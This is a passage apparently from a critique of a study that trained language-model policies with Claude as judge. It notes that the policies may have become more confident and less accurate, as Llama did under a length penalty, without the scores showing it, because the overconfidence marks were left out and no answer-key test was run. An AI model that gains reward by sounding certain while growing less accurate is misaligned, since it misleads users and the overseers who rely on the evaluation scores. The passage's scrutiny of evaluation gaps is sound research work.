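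The more serious gap is that the policies could have become somewhat more certain and less accurate, as Llama did under the length penalty, without any change in the reported scores. Claude had to mark answers that sounded more certain than their evidence justified, but the results do not include those marks. The researchers also did not test the trained policies on questions with known answers. A large loss of accuracy would probably have lowered the quality ratings, but a judge without an answer key can miss confident mistakes.
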